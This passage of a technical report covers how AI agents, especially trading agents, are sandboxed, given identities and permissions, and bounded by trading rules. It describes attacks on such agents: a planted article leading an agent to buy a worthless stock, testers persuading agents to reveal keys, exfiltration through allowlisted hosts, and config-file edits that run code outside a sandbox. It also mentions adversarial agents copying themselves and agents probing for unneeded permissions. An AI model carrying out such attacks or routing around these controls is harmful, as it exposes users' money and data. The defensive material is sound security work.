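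For this to work, programs must have no other route to the network. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox did not guarantee this, as Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. It changed the settings common tools use to find the network, so that their traffic went nowhere, but other programs could ignore those settings and connect anyway. Wiesen calls this protection only "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user account and uses the firewall to block all of that account's outgoing traffic, but setting it up requires administrator rights. OpenAI also considered AppContainer, Microsoft's own sandbox for applications, but it suits programs whose needs the developer knows in advance, and a coding agent may start almost any tool on the machine.

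An allowlist can stop a script from sending files to an unknown server, but Anthropic warns that hostile code may still reach hosts that are not on the list. This is possible because Anthropic's proxy, by default, relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not read encrypted traffic. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but the operator has to install and manage an extra security certificate inside the sandbox.

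The list also tends to grow. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the sandbox on GitLab, a platform where teams store and build software. By default, agents there can reach little beyond GitLab itself. An optional list for developers adds more than a hundred entries, including public code sites and cloud storage services, and GitLab warns that an agent could send data out through these sites and services. A trading agent needs a much shorter list, perhaps just the broker and one news source.

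### Credentials outside the sandbox

If a script holds the broker's key, it can pass that key to a stranger, who can then trade from another computer after the sandbox is gone. The remedy is to keep the key out of the sandbox and have the proxy add it to outgoing requests. In *Tracekit Box*, the microVM contains only a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key in a single field of the request, and only for hosts that match exactly. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder and the key anywhere else and removes the key from replies.

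OpenAI's cloud version of Codex takes a simpler approach, making secrets available while it prepares the environment and removing them before the agent starts. This is enough for downloading a private software package during setup, but not for an agent that has to log in to a broker throughout the day.

A proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic before it can add a key. A developer can instead write a custom tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. Both approaches take extra work, but strict network rules can't replace them. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's Red Team reports cases where network rules blocked direct theft of the keys, but testers still obtained them by persuading the agent to reveal them in the chat.

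Keeping the key outside prevents its theft but not its misuse, because the agent can still send requests through the proxy.

### One script through the layers

Suppose the agent runs in a microVM with a file sandbox, a system-call filter and a proxy that adds the broker's key. The agent writes `average.py`, which downloads a year of prices for ROAR, calculates a moving average and saves a chart.

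1. The model requests the command. The surrounding software compares its text with the permission rules and finds nothing to refuse.
2. The software passes the command to the microVM, which starts Python under an account without administrator rights.
3. The script opens its working folder, which the file sandbox permits. If the script tried to open the customer's tax return, it would fail, because that file isn't in the microVM at all. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for software projects, notes that in such cases the model just gets back an ordinary error such as "No such file or directory".
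4. The filter checks the script's system calls, and the microVM's own kernel carries out the permitted ones.
5. The script requests prices from the broker. The proxy finds the broker on the allowlist, adds the key and forwards the request. It would refuse a request to any other host.
6. The prices come back through the proxy, the script saves its chart, and the software returns the output to the model. When the task is over, the operator can delete the microVM along with anything hostile left in it.

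Now suppose a planted article persuades the agent to add to the script a line that orders $10,000 of a worthless stock. The file sandbox still lets the script run. The order uses the same kinds of system calls as the price request and goes to the same host, so the filter and the allowlist permit it, and the proxy adds the key. The customer ends up owning the stock even though every layer worked correctly. The main limit of a sandbox for trading is that it restricts where a request can go but cannot distinguish a good order from a bad one if both go to a permitted broker.

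A proxy that reads requests could block some of them based on their type or web path. *Sandlock* offers this kind of control and notes that the common sandboxing tools it compares do not. But the proxy can't distinguish between two orders sent to the same path unless it also checks the stock and the amount.

Anthropic reached a similar view of allowlists after files left Cowork through one of the company's own addresses, which was on the allowlist. It now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the entry allows every function available at that address. Anthropic's fix was a proxy that passes a request to the company's service only if the request carries the token issued to the virtual machine that sent it. The proxy blocks requests that use someone else's account, but it would not stop the $10,000 order, which uses the customer's own account and key.

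### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's Red Team divides its advice into three controls that it considers mandatory and six that it recommends.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved destinations | Mandatory | Open connections let data out and give an attacker remote access |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | The computer runs some files automatically, so changing them can cause code to run outside the sandbox |
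| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | These files can contain commands that the product runs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Other files contain secrets and information about the computer |
| Put the whole development program and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | Add-ons often run outside a sandbox that covers only shell commands |
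| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel could expose the whole computer |
| Ask for fresh approval of every exception | Recommended | A stored approval could later cover a hostile action |
| Supply secrets only as a task needs them | Recommended | A hijacked agent can then misuse only the current task's secrets |
| Delete and rebuild sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Old ones accumulate secrets, private code and leftover tools |

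Configuration files need their own rule because many of them are inside the workspace, where the agent can otherwise write freely. A coding agent's configuration may include hooks, which are commands that the product runs automatically at certain moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. It may also include the commands that start local MCP servers. Products often run both outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit these files can cause code to run later with the user's full permissions, without ever leaving the workspace itself. Other configuration files contain standing instructions for the agent or lists of commands it may use, so one bad edit can affect every later session. If the files are part of a shared project, the edit also reaches everyone who copies the project.

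For this reason, NVIDIA requires the user to make the edit by hand, not just approve it on screen. The same reasoning applies to any trading cap that the user's software reads from a file.

For most other actions, NVIDIA suggests refusing by default and granting approval case by case. The agent can freely read and write files in its workspace, apart from the configuration files, and specific exceptions allow other actions that a task needs. A company-wide list of forbidden files overrides all other permissions, including the user's approval. The aim is to keep approval requests rare enough that people still read them.

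Codex and Claude Code follow part of this advice by default. Codex makes its configuration folders read-only, and the Claude Code sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files. Both let commands read widely outside the workspace, which NVIDIA recommends against.

NVIDIA bases the list on its testers' experience and does not measure how much each control contributes. Its guidance also excludes harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which the company treats as the user's responsibility. For a trading agent, such output includes a recommendation to buy a worthless stock.

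### The whole agent or only its tools

Current products differ most in how much of the agent they put inside the sandbox. "Agent loop" here means the software that calls the model, receives its tool calls and passes them on.

| Product | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | The agent loop, file tools, MCP servers and hooks |
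| Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process, including file tools and hooks | The network proxy |
| Claude Code in a cloud session | The whole session, in a virtual machine | The network proxy and the user's GitHub token |
| Claude Cowork | Code that the agent executes | The agent loop and local MCP servers |
| Codex on the user's computer | Commands and the programs they start | The agent loop |

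In the first arrangement, the file sandbox does not cover the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. Apache Magpie explains that only the product's permission rules stop those tools from opening a private file, so a secure setup has to block the file in both the sandbox and the permission rules. Anthropic advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone for fully unattended runs.

Putting everything inside the sandbox avoids that gap. Listen Labs, which runs its agent this way, says it is also simpler. With the loop outside, the company would have had to save and restore each run's state separately, and each tool call would have needed a network request of about 100 milliseconds, adding 30 seconds to a task with 300 calls.

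Keeping the loop outside the sandbox also has advantages. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out so that the agent could still respond and help with the problem. The company considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. However, one advantage of the original design was that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. OpenAI also advises developers to keep the loop, approvals and records in trusted infrastructure, where code that the model writes can't reach them.

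*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used OpenClaw-type agents, which run on the user's computer and accept add-ons from strangers. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code can therefore interfere with the file access controls, which violates Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. One of the four, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, wraps an existing agent in a secure runtime because adding security to a finished agent is hard.

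Where the agent loop runs seems to matter less than whether any tool can reach files or the network without an enforced check. Running the loop outside the sandbox is safe enough if every tool that can reach files or the network runs inside. If any of these tools run outside, their permission rules have to be as reliable as the sandbox.

### When the sandbox cannot start

These protections work only if the sandbox is running. GitLab's agents carry out automated jobs, called flows, inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. If the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the control fails open by default, meaning that GitLab runs the flow anyway and puts a warning in the job's log. The network rules then do not apply, and the agent can connect to anything the underlying machine can reach. GitLab's reason is that work should continue while the warning alerts the team, but the warning is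 of little use if nobody reads the log until the job is over.

An administrator can now require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox cannot start. Projects cannot turn this requirement off in their configuration files. GitLab still does not guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image or setup script, because those projects control the program that the requirement checks for. Setup scripts also run outside the sandbox with the credentials of whoever starts the flow, so a person who can edit the configuration file can affect other people's runs. GitLab also suggests a firewall around the machine, which would work even if the sandbox never started.

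Claude Code's built-in sandbox has the same default. If a required component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless someone has changed a setting to make it refuse.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favors refusal, but refusal can also block legitimate work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident in June 2026 in which flows with the default setup could not start while sandboxing was active, because the sandbox's proxy did not support a type of connection they needed. Similarly, a trading agent that refuses to start can't sell falling shares. Still, missing a trade is better than running unreviewed code on an unprotected machine that also holds the customer's files and keys.

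### Local and shared agents

Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing and updating programs, argues that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for many of the agents businesses use. It distinguishes local agents, which are general assistants on one person's computer, from shared agents, which an organization hosts for a specific task. A sandbox makes sense for a local agent because the agent can use the owner's files, commands and passwords. A shared agent's tools are typically ordinary web services, which companies can secure as they have for years, with logins, permissions and network rules.

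The argument holds if the shared agent is built this way, but NVIDIA's Red Team often found otherwise. Over six months it assessed a range of agents, most of which people used through a chat program. The ones it could exploit typically had tools that could run arbitrary code, no restrictions on outgoing connections, and secrets in plain text. Some held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone authorized on the internal network. The findings show that shared agents can have the same weaknesses as local ones, but not how common those weaknesses are, because NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how it chose them.

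*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for each session, because when users share an agent, a sandbox that persists can carry material from one user's session into another's. On a trading desk, a file left over from one client's work could influence the next client's orders.

A hosted trading agent whose only tools are the broker's price and order functions fits Octopus Deploy's description. It runs no code of its own, so a sandbox would add little to the broker's checks on its key. If the firm later gives the agent a Python tool for analyzing prices, the agent will run code that nobody has reviewed. That code needs a sandbox even though the agent is shared.

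## How roles and permissions are given to agents

A broker decides whether to accept an order partly by checking the credential sent with it. That credential may belong to the customer, to the agent, or to the agent acting for a named customer. The choice affects how much a misled agent can do and how much anyone can later find out about what it did.

### Borrowed logins and separate identities

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it a person's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on how organizations deploy agents, reports that this has quickly become common. People also run agents under their own accounts on their own computers, which doesn't require sharing a password. Either way, the agent can do everything the person can, however small the task, and the records show the person's name even when the agent acted. Financial firms need non-repudiation, which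 means evidence that prevents someone from denying a transaction they made. But a customer who shares a login with an agent can plausibly deny any order in the account.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie them to the person or system that operates it. Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax recommends a separate identity in every case in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), an interview with Help Net Security. Whether the agent's requests also include a user's identity depends on whom it is working for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business across all customers, so it acts only as itself. An agent that changes servers for an engineer does a task for one person, so each of its requests also includes the engineer's identity. By the same test, a firm's nightly rebalancing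 agent would act only as itself, while an assistant that buys shares when a portfolio manager asks would also include the manager's identity.

Separate identities need upkeep. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes identities that remain after their agents are gone, unused credentials that attackers can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorization stays the same. For example, if a firm replaces the model behind its trading agent, the new model inherits permissions that somebody approved for the old one.

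Consumer services have a harder problem because they don't control the customer's agent. If the customer has shared a password, the service may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

### The intersection rule

An agent acting for a user should be able to take an action only if the user is allowed to take it, the agent is allowed to take it, and the task requires it. Thakker's rule that the agent may do only what both parties are allowed to do covers the first two conditions. *Preparing for agentic AI*, AWS's guide for financial firms, likewise ties an agent's authorization to the permissions of whoever calls it. The third condition applies least privilege to the task.

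Leaving out any one of the sets would allow actions that should be blocked. Without U, a junior analyst who may not trade could ask the trading agent to do it, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Without A, an assistant that reads web pages would hold the manager's right to place orders. Without T, an agent asked only for a share price could cancel the day's orders.

Suppose a portfolio manager may read prices, read positions, place orders and cancel orders, but may not change the firm's trading limits. The manager gives one task to each of three agents.

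| Agent's role | What the role permits | Task | What the task needs | What the agent may do | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Read prices, read positions | Find ROAR's cheapest rival and buy it | Read prices, place orders | Read prices | Placing orders, which the role lacks |
| Trading | Read prices, read positions, place orders, cancel orders | Buy $100 of ROAR | Read prices, place orders | Read prices, place orders | Canceling orders, which the task doesn't need |
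| Risk | Read prices, read positions, cancel orders, change limits | Cancel open ROAR orders and raise the order cap | Cancel orders, change limits | Cancel orders | Changing limits, which the manager may not do |

The rule is meant to refuse the requests in the first and third rows. The manager can send the purchase to the trading agent instead, but has to ask a colleague with the right authority to raise the cap.

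An agent that works for the business as a whole has no single user, so only A and T apply. Its role must be defined more carefully, because no user's permissions will narrow it.

The intersection is only as precise as the permissions in it. "Place orders" covers any stock, so in the second row a planted article could still steer the agent to a different stock. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the OAuth standard described below, as a way to grant narrower permissions. A firm could use it to replace "place orders" with "buy ROAR, up to $100".

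### How a token carries permissions

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An agent that acts for the portfolio manager could get access as follows.

1. An administrator registers the agent with an identifier, a credential of its own, a role and a named owner.
2. The manager logs in to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. The agent takes no part in the login and never holds the password.
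3. The server shows the manager the permissions that the agent's software has requested. OAuth calls these scopes, and two of them might be `prices:read` and `orders:create`. The firm should set up the server to strike out any scope that the manager or the agent may not have.
4. The server issues an access token, a signed message that states the scopes, the service the token is for and the time it expires. Attribit's *Security leaders*, a page for security managers, describes a draft extension of OAuth that also names the acting agent inside the user's token.
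5. The agent's software, or a proxy outside the sandbox, attaches the token to the order.
6. The broker checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended service and the scope. If any check fails, it refuses the order.
7. When the token expires, the software has to get another. If the manager has withdrawn consent by then, the server refuses.

According to NIST, an API key doesn't prove who is using it and generally gives access to the whole service. Some companies, such as Kraken, do attach permissions to keys.

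A short-lived token is less useful to a thief than a long-lived one. But Thakker warns against storing it next to a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens, because a thief who copies both gets long-term access. Most tokens also work for anyone who presents them. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a copied token useless on its own by requiring the sender of each request to prove that it holds a particular private key.

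These measures don't stop a misled agent from placing a harmful order while its token is valid, because placing an order takes only a moment. Expiry mainly limits how long someone can use a stolen token or access that nobody remembered to revoke.

The scheme also depends on keeping the server's signing key secret. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens in September. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that the guidelines cite, in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The guidelines therefore cover the storage and use of signing keys as well as token lifetimes, revocation and logging.

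### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, which Robinhood uses to connect outside agents, bases its authorization rules on OAuth. When an agent's software contacts a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and directs the software to an authorization server. The user logs in there through a browser, and the software receives a token only for the protected server.

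Under the protocol's 2025 specification, a server must reject tokens meant for a different server and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. A server between the agent and a broker therefore needs a separate token for the broker. According to Thakker, if every service forwards the caller's token, each one becomes another place to steal it.

These rules apply to servers that the agent reaches over the web. A server on the user's own computer usually takes its credentials from local settings, as Alpaca's does. The user then sees no consent screen and grants no scopes, and the key has only the restrictions that the broker has attached to it.

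The protocol also has a feature called elicitation, which prompts the user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST notes that it could be misused to collect passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but the warning does not block such requests.

### Rules for each tool, and a record of each action

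A scope covers a whole class of actions, so the code behind each tool needs its own rules. AWS advises firms to validate inputs at the point where the tool runs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a risk framework developed at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. One of its sample risks is a tool that fails to verify the user's identity or permissions before a privileged action.

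Suppose an order tool logs in to the broker with the firm's master key and has the model fill in the "requested by" field. A misled model can enter the manager's name. The tool should instead take the name from the verified token, which the model can't edit.

Rules are hard to keep consistent when they are spread across dozens of tools. A firm can instead keep them in one policy decision point that every tool queries. NIST mentions AuthZEN, a specification that standardizes this query. Some tools should also be split in two. For example, Thakker would let an agent propose a change to a company's servers but require a separate permission to apply it, after the same review a human's change would get.

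A log is the last thing needed to trace an action to a person. A useful entry records the user, the agent, the tool and its arguments, the decision and the time for each tool call. AWS recommends that nobody be able to alter the entries, and that they preserve the original source of a request when one agent calls another. In a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, JPMorgan Chase also asks for records of who authorized an action and under which scope. If a proxy uses a single credential for every agent, tracing can fail because the service's log shows the same name for every call.

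In cases of prompt injection, even a complete log can show only that the agent placed an order during the manager's task, not that the manager wanted it.

### Delegation between agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. Suppose the manager's trading agent asks a research agent to compare ROAR with its rivals. If the trading agent forwards its own token, the research agent can place orders too. Authority should shrink, or at least not grow, with each handoff.

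P₀ is the set of permissions the manager grants, and Pₖ is the set held by the k-th agent in the chain. Each agent's permissions must satisfy Pₖ ⊆ Pₖ₋₁, and they can't expire later or carry a larger budget than the previous agent's. If the n agents have permission sets A₁ to Aₙ, the last agent can do no more than U ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ T, so adding an agent can remove permissions but never add any. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry the original authorization along the chain and narrow it on the way.

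Permissions restrict what each agent can do, but not how it influences other agents. A research agent with no right to trade can still recommend a worthless stock to a trading agent that has that right. The trading agent therefore has to treat the research agent's report as untrusted text, just as it would treat a web page.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested SAGA, a system that controls which agents may contact one another. They found earlier designs for agent identity and delegation largely theoretical. Users register themselves and their agents with a central service, the Provider, and only a verified human can open an account. Each user writes a contact policy for each agent, listing who may contact it and how many one-time keys each caller may receive.

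One sample policy allows 15 keys to Alice's calendar agent, 10 to any other calendar agent at her company and 25 to the company's remaining agents. The most specific matching rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15 keys even though it also fits the rule that allows 25.

1. B asks the Provider for access to A. The Provider checks A's policy, gives B a single one-time key and reduces B's remaining allowance by one.
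2. B connects to A and presents the key. Each agent checks that the other's registration is genuine.
3. Both agents compute the same secret, A from the private half of the one-time key and B from the private half of its own long-term key. They use a standard method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, that never sends the secret over the network.
4. A creates a token with an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and B's public key, then encrypts it with the shared secret and sends it to B.
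5. B attaches the token to each request. A checks that it issued the token to B and that neither the time nor the requests have run out. The Provider takes no part in this stage.

If a policy allows b keys and each token allows Q requests, agent B can make at most bQ requests unless agent A's user raises the allowance. For example, 15 keys and 10 requests per token allow 150 requests. A's user can stop B sooner by removing it from the contact policy, which also prevents B from using any token it already holds. Deactivating B has the same effect, but only B's user can do that.

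A smaller Q limits the damage from a hijacked agent but requires B to contact the Provider more often. For m requests, the added delay is roughly (R + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉, where R is the round-trip time to the Provider and c is the time for the cryptography. Syros and colleagues measured c at 7 milliseconds. With Q set to 10 and the agents and Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three test tasks. That was under 0.6% of the total time even for the fastest task, because the language models took far longer.

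The team also built eight adversarial agents. SAGA stopped seven of them, including one that reused another agent's token and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth held a valid token and got through until the token expired, as the design allows. These tests confirm that the software enforces its own rules, but they provide less evidence about attacks that violate the paper's assumptions, which include an honest Provider, secure user passwords and secret keys that stay secret.

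SAGA also leaves part of the delegation problem open, because its tokens limit time and the number of requests but have no field for permitted actions or amounts. Ten requests could mean ten orders for $100 or ten for $100,000. An agent that copies itself and shares its keys gives the copy all of its own authority but no more. A trading firm could use SAGA to decide which agents may talk to its trading agent, but would still need the intersection rule and trading limits to decide what those agents may ask for.

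### Fixed roles or permissions for each task

Everything so far assumes somebody has chosen the sets A and T sensibly. The traditional way to choose A is to give each agent a fixed role, like an employee's. Auditors know how to review roles, and companies already have software and procedures for them. AWS advises firms to start from the controls they apply to human staff and work out which of them suit agents.

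The case against fixed roles is that an agent's tasks vary much more than the tasks in a job description. One assistant might summarize news on Monday, rebalance a portfolio on Tuesday and collect tax records on Wednesday. A single role for all three has to include every permission any of them needs, so the assistant can trade even when its task is only to summarize news. Separate roles avoid this but multiply quickly, and even a few dozen are tedious to maintain.

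NIST says overly broad roles were already a problem with human users and expects agents to make it worse. An agent works faster than a person and may try several routes to its goal, some of them through tools nobody expected it to use. When it looks for a way around an obstacle, it may well find unneeded permissions that an employee might never notice.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes combining the two approaches. A fixed role limits what the agent may ever do, and each task gets a smaller set of tools within that limit. One example is a financial agent with a tool for looking up market data and another for executing trades. During a research task, the agent has only the first tool, much as if its trader role had been switched off. When the task is to execute a trade, it has only the second.

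The ceiling makes mistakes in the task permissions less serious. If somebody wrongly gives a read-only agent a tool for sending email, the role check still blocks the call. People can review the ceiling carefully because it rarely changes, while software adjusts the task permissions many times a day.

However, somebody still has to write those permissions correctly. Doing this for every task is tiring, and people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving, which NIST calls consent fatigue. In the design described in Del Rosario and colleagues' guide, a planning model divides the job into steps and names the tools for each before the agent reads any outside material. This protects the plan from hostile text on web pages, but not from the planner's own errors. The guide cites research showing that models can write "convincingly wrong" plans, which even experts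 approve. For high-stakes work, it recommends that an expert review the whole plan before the first step, which means fewer interruptions but relies on the expert to spot the mistake.

In one version of the design, the planning model assigns the agent's role as well as its tools, which could also weaken the ceiling. If the planner revises its plan after reading the results of earlier steps, hostile text in those results might lead it to choose a more powerful role. The role should therefore come from a registry that the model can't change.

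In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, a task's list of tools overrides the agent's own list. If the task list includes a tool by mistake, the agent can use it even if its own list omits it. CrewAI had no role-based access control when the guide appeared, and a developer who wanted the agent's list to be a firm limit would have had to add that check separately.

Combining roles with task permissions still looks better than using either alone, because an error in the task permissions can do no more harm than the role allows. The combination helps most with permissions that an agent never needs. For example, a trading agent's role can leave out withdrawals, so no planning error can move cash out of the account. But the role has to include buying shares, so the safety of purchases depends on the task permissions and on limits on the amount.

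### What standards bodies and governments have published

NIST has published the most detailed series on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from its cybersecurity center, began the series in February 2026. In it, NIST asked, among other things, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. The paper drew more than 600 responses. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, published its own white paper on AI and identity in October 2025. In March 2026, it responded to a separate NIST request for information about AI agent security, warning that the controls organizations have put in place fall short of the fine-grained control that people expect from identity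 systems (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

In October, after the August post on bad habits and the September guidelines on tokens, NIST set out ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. Decisions about what the agent may do should be separate from what it tries to do, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

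NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practice guide with example designs. Meanwhile, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity center, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

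Singapore released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no other formal framework for agentic AI at the time, and noted that neither the European Union nor the United States had one. Singapore's framework describes agentic AI as systems that use agents to plan across multiple steps to reach set objectives, but it states that there is no consensus on what an agent is. This complicates identity management because a firm has to decide which of its programs to register as agents. A script that places the same order every morning probably isn't one, but the answer is less clear if a language model chooses the order's size.

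The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, are working on agents that deal with government services. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports how Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated national ID systems in a November 2026 webinar. Eichholtzer rated them as strong at confirming who approved an action, partly able to show whom the agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built".

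Eichholtzer also listed what a grant of authority should record, including who gave it, who may act, what they may do and within what limits, how long it lasts, and whether the holder may pass it on. Agents should have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login. The ITU has set up a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, and scheduled its first in-person meeting for November 30 in Paris.

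Experts still disagree on whether agents need new identity standards or extensions of existing ones. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said responses to the concept paper included both views, but more people favored building on existing standards. OAuth and similar standards can already supply short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, so a firm can stop sharing passwords with agents without waiting for new standards. The case for new standards is stronger where agents from different organizations delegate to one another, because no single company controls the whole chain of delegation.

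## Trading limits in regulation and in products for agents

Roles do not limit the size of an order, so brokers also need limits on the amount. American brokers have had to set such limits since 2011, because by then trading programs could send orders much faster than people could check them. Companies that let customers connect AI agents now offer some of the same controls on a smaller scale.

### The American market access rule

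Only a member of a stock exchange, or a subscriber to a similar trading system, can send orders there directly. By 2010 many brokers with this access let customers trade under the broker's identifier, in some cases with no check on the orders before they reached the market. The industry called this unchecked access "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that it accounted for 38% of daily trading volume in US stocks. The broker was legally responsible for all of these trades, even if it could not see or stop them.

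The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. To show why checks must come before the trade, the SEC described a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule requires a broker with market access to do the following.

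1. Set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and block orders that would exceed them.
2. Block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period, or because they appear to be duplicates.
3. Block orders for securities that the broker or the customer may not trade, and let only authorized people use its trading systems.
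4. Keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions for some legal checks.

The rule contains no dollar figures. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), each broker chooses its thresholds using reasonable business judgment. The broker should be ready to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully limit its exposure. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

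Exclusive control means that a customer cannot adjust the limits on its own trading. A broker may use another company's software to run the checks, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may change a limit during the day. These rules are close to Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

The rule covers orders from both people and programs. It does not apply to futures contracts, or to a broker that reaches the market only through another broker. In that case, the broker providing access must set a threshold for the other broker as a whole, but not for each of that broker's customers.

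### What the European rules add

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept its own version after leaving the European Union. RTS 6 lists the checks a firm needs more specifically than the American rule does, including limits on each order's price, value and number of shares, and on how many messages the firm may send to a market.

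A firm must count every order toward these limits as soon as it sends the order, even if no trade has happened yet. The firm also needs a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the trading system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management staff must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it. This is a form of separation of duty, and it prevents traders from raising a limit themselves when it blocks an order they want to send.

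The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) adds that the firm should be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. To cancel the right subset, the firm must know which algorithm and trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The kill function does not reverse completed trades or sell what the firm already holds.

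The trader in charge and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both watch algorithmic trading as it happens. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. In that time, the malfunctioning program in the SEC's example would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million, so alerts can't replace checks that block orders in advance.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading about a year after the market access rule took effect. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

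The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter kept Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the router. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter.

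While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's router sent millions of orders and obtained 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

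Knight's unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million cap on its total positions, but no software enforced the cap. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place and was not connected to the system that entered orders, so it could not stop an order. It also sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Under heavy trading, its figures were late and inaccurate.

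Senior employees noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but the account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and the router stayed connected while the technology staff looked for the cause.

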